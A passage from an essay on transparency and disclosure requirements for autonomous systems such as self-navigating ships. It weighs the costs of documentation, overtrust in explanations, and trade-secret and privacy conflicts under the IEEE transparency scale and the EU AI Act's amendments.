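Critics of disclosure rules can point out that it is easier to produce documents than to help people understand a system. A maker can satisfy level 1 for users with a 400-page manual, and Article 13 with instructions that list every imaginable limit. The company then has a certificate, but its supervisor still doesn't know what the ship will do if it loses its position signal. The paperwork also costs money, which is hardest on small makers. The AI Act already let small and medium-sized companies provide simplified technical documentation, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger ones. This saves them work but may leave their customers with less evidence.

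The objection is fair, but it applies more to weak tests than to disclosure itself. An operator can test the manual by having supervisors read it and then predict what the ship will do. A flag state could do the same before certifying the ship. If the supervisors' predictions are often wrong, the manual has failed, however complete it is. The maker can then rewrite it and repeat the test with different supervisors.

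Documents that nobody reads at the console can still be valuable later. An insurer or court may rely on a dated list of known limits as evidence of what the maker knew when it sold the ship. Learning systems may score badly on the higher levels, but Winfield and colleagues argue that an assessment is most useful when it exposes such gaps, because a buyer who sees a low score can add an independent sensor or keep the ship out of crowded water.

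They also acknowledge that disclosure can create overconfidence, citing research by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which tools for explaining a model led people to trust it too much. A higher level on the IEEE scale is not automatically safer, so an operator should test whether supervisors make better decisions with a "why" function before paying for one.

### Secrets and security

Makers also worry that disclosure will reveal valuable designs or help attackers. Winfield and colleagues take this concern seriously and note that hiding a system's workings is often the first line of defence. Disclosure can also conflict with privacy. For example, a log used to explain why a delivery vessel stopped may contain pictures of people swimming in the harbour.

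Dividing recipients into groups resolves much of this, because the maker can give each group only the information its level requires. Certifiers may need source code to repeat the maker's tests, but supervisors don't. In the hospital example, the vacuum cleaner's log records high-level decisions but no personal data.

Regulators need stronger powers because a maker may cite secrecy to hide a fault. For some systems built on general-purpose models such as large language models, the July amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to the system and explain it. The office can also require them to keep relevant data and can fine those that supply misleading information. When it builds a case against a company, it must respect other companies' business secrets in deciding what that company may see. These powers do not give operators a copy of the evidence, so a shipping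 company still has to negotiate its own access.
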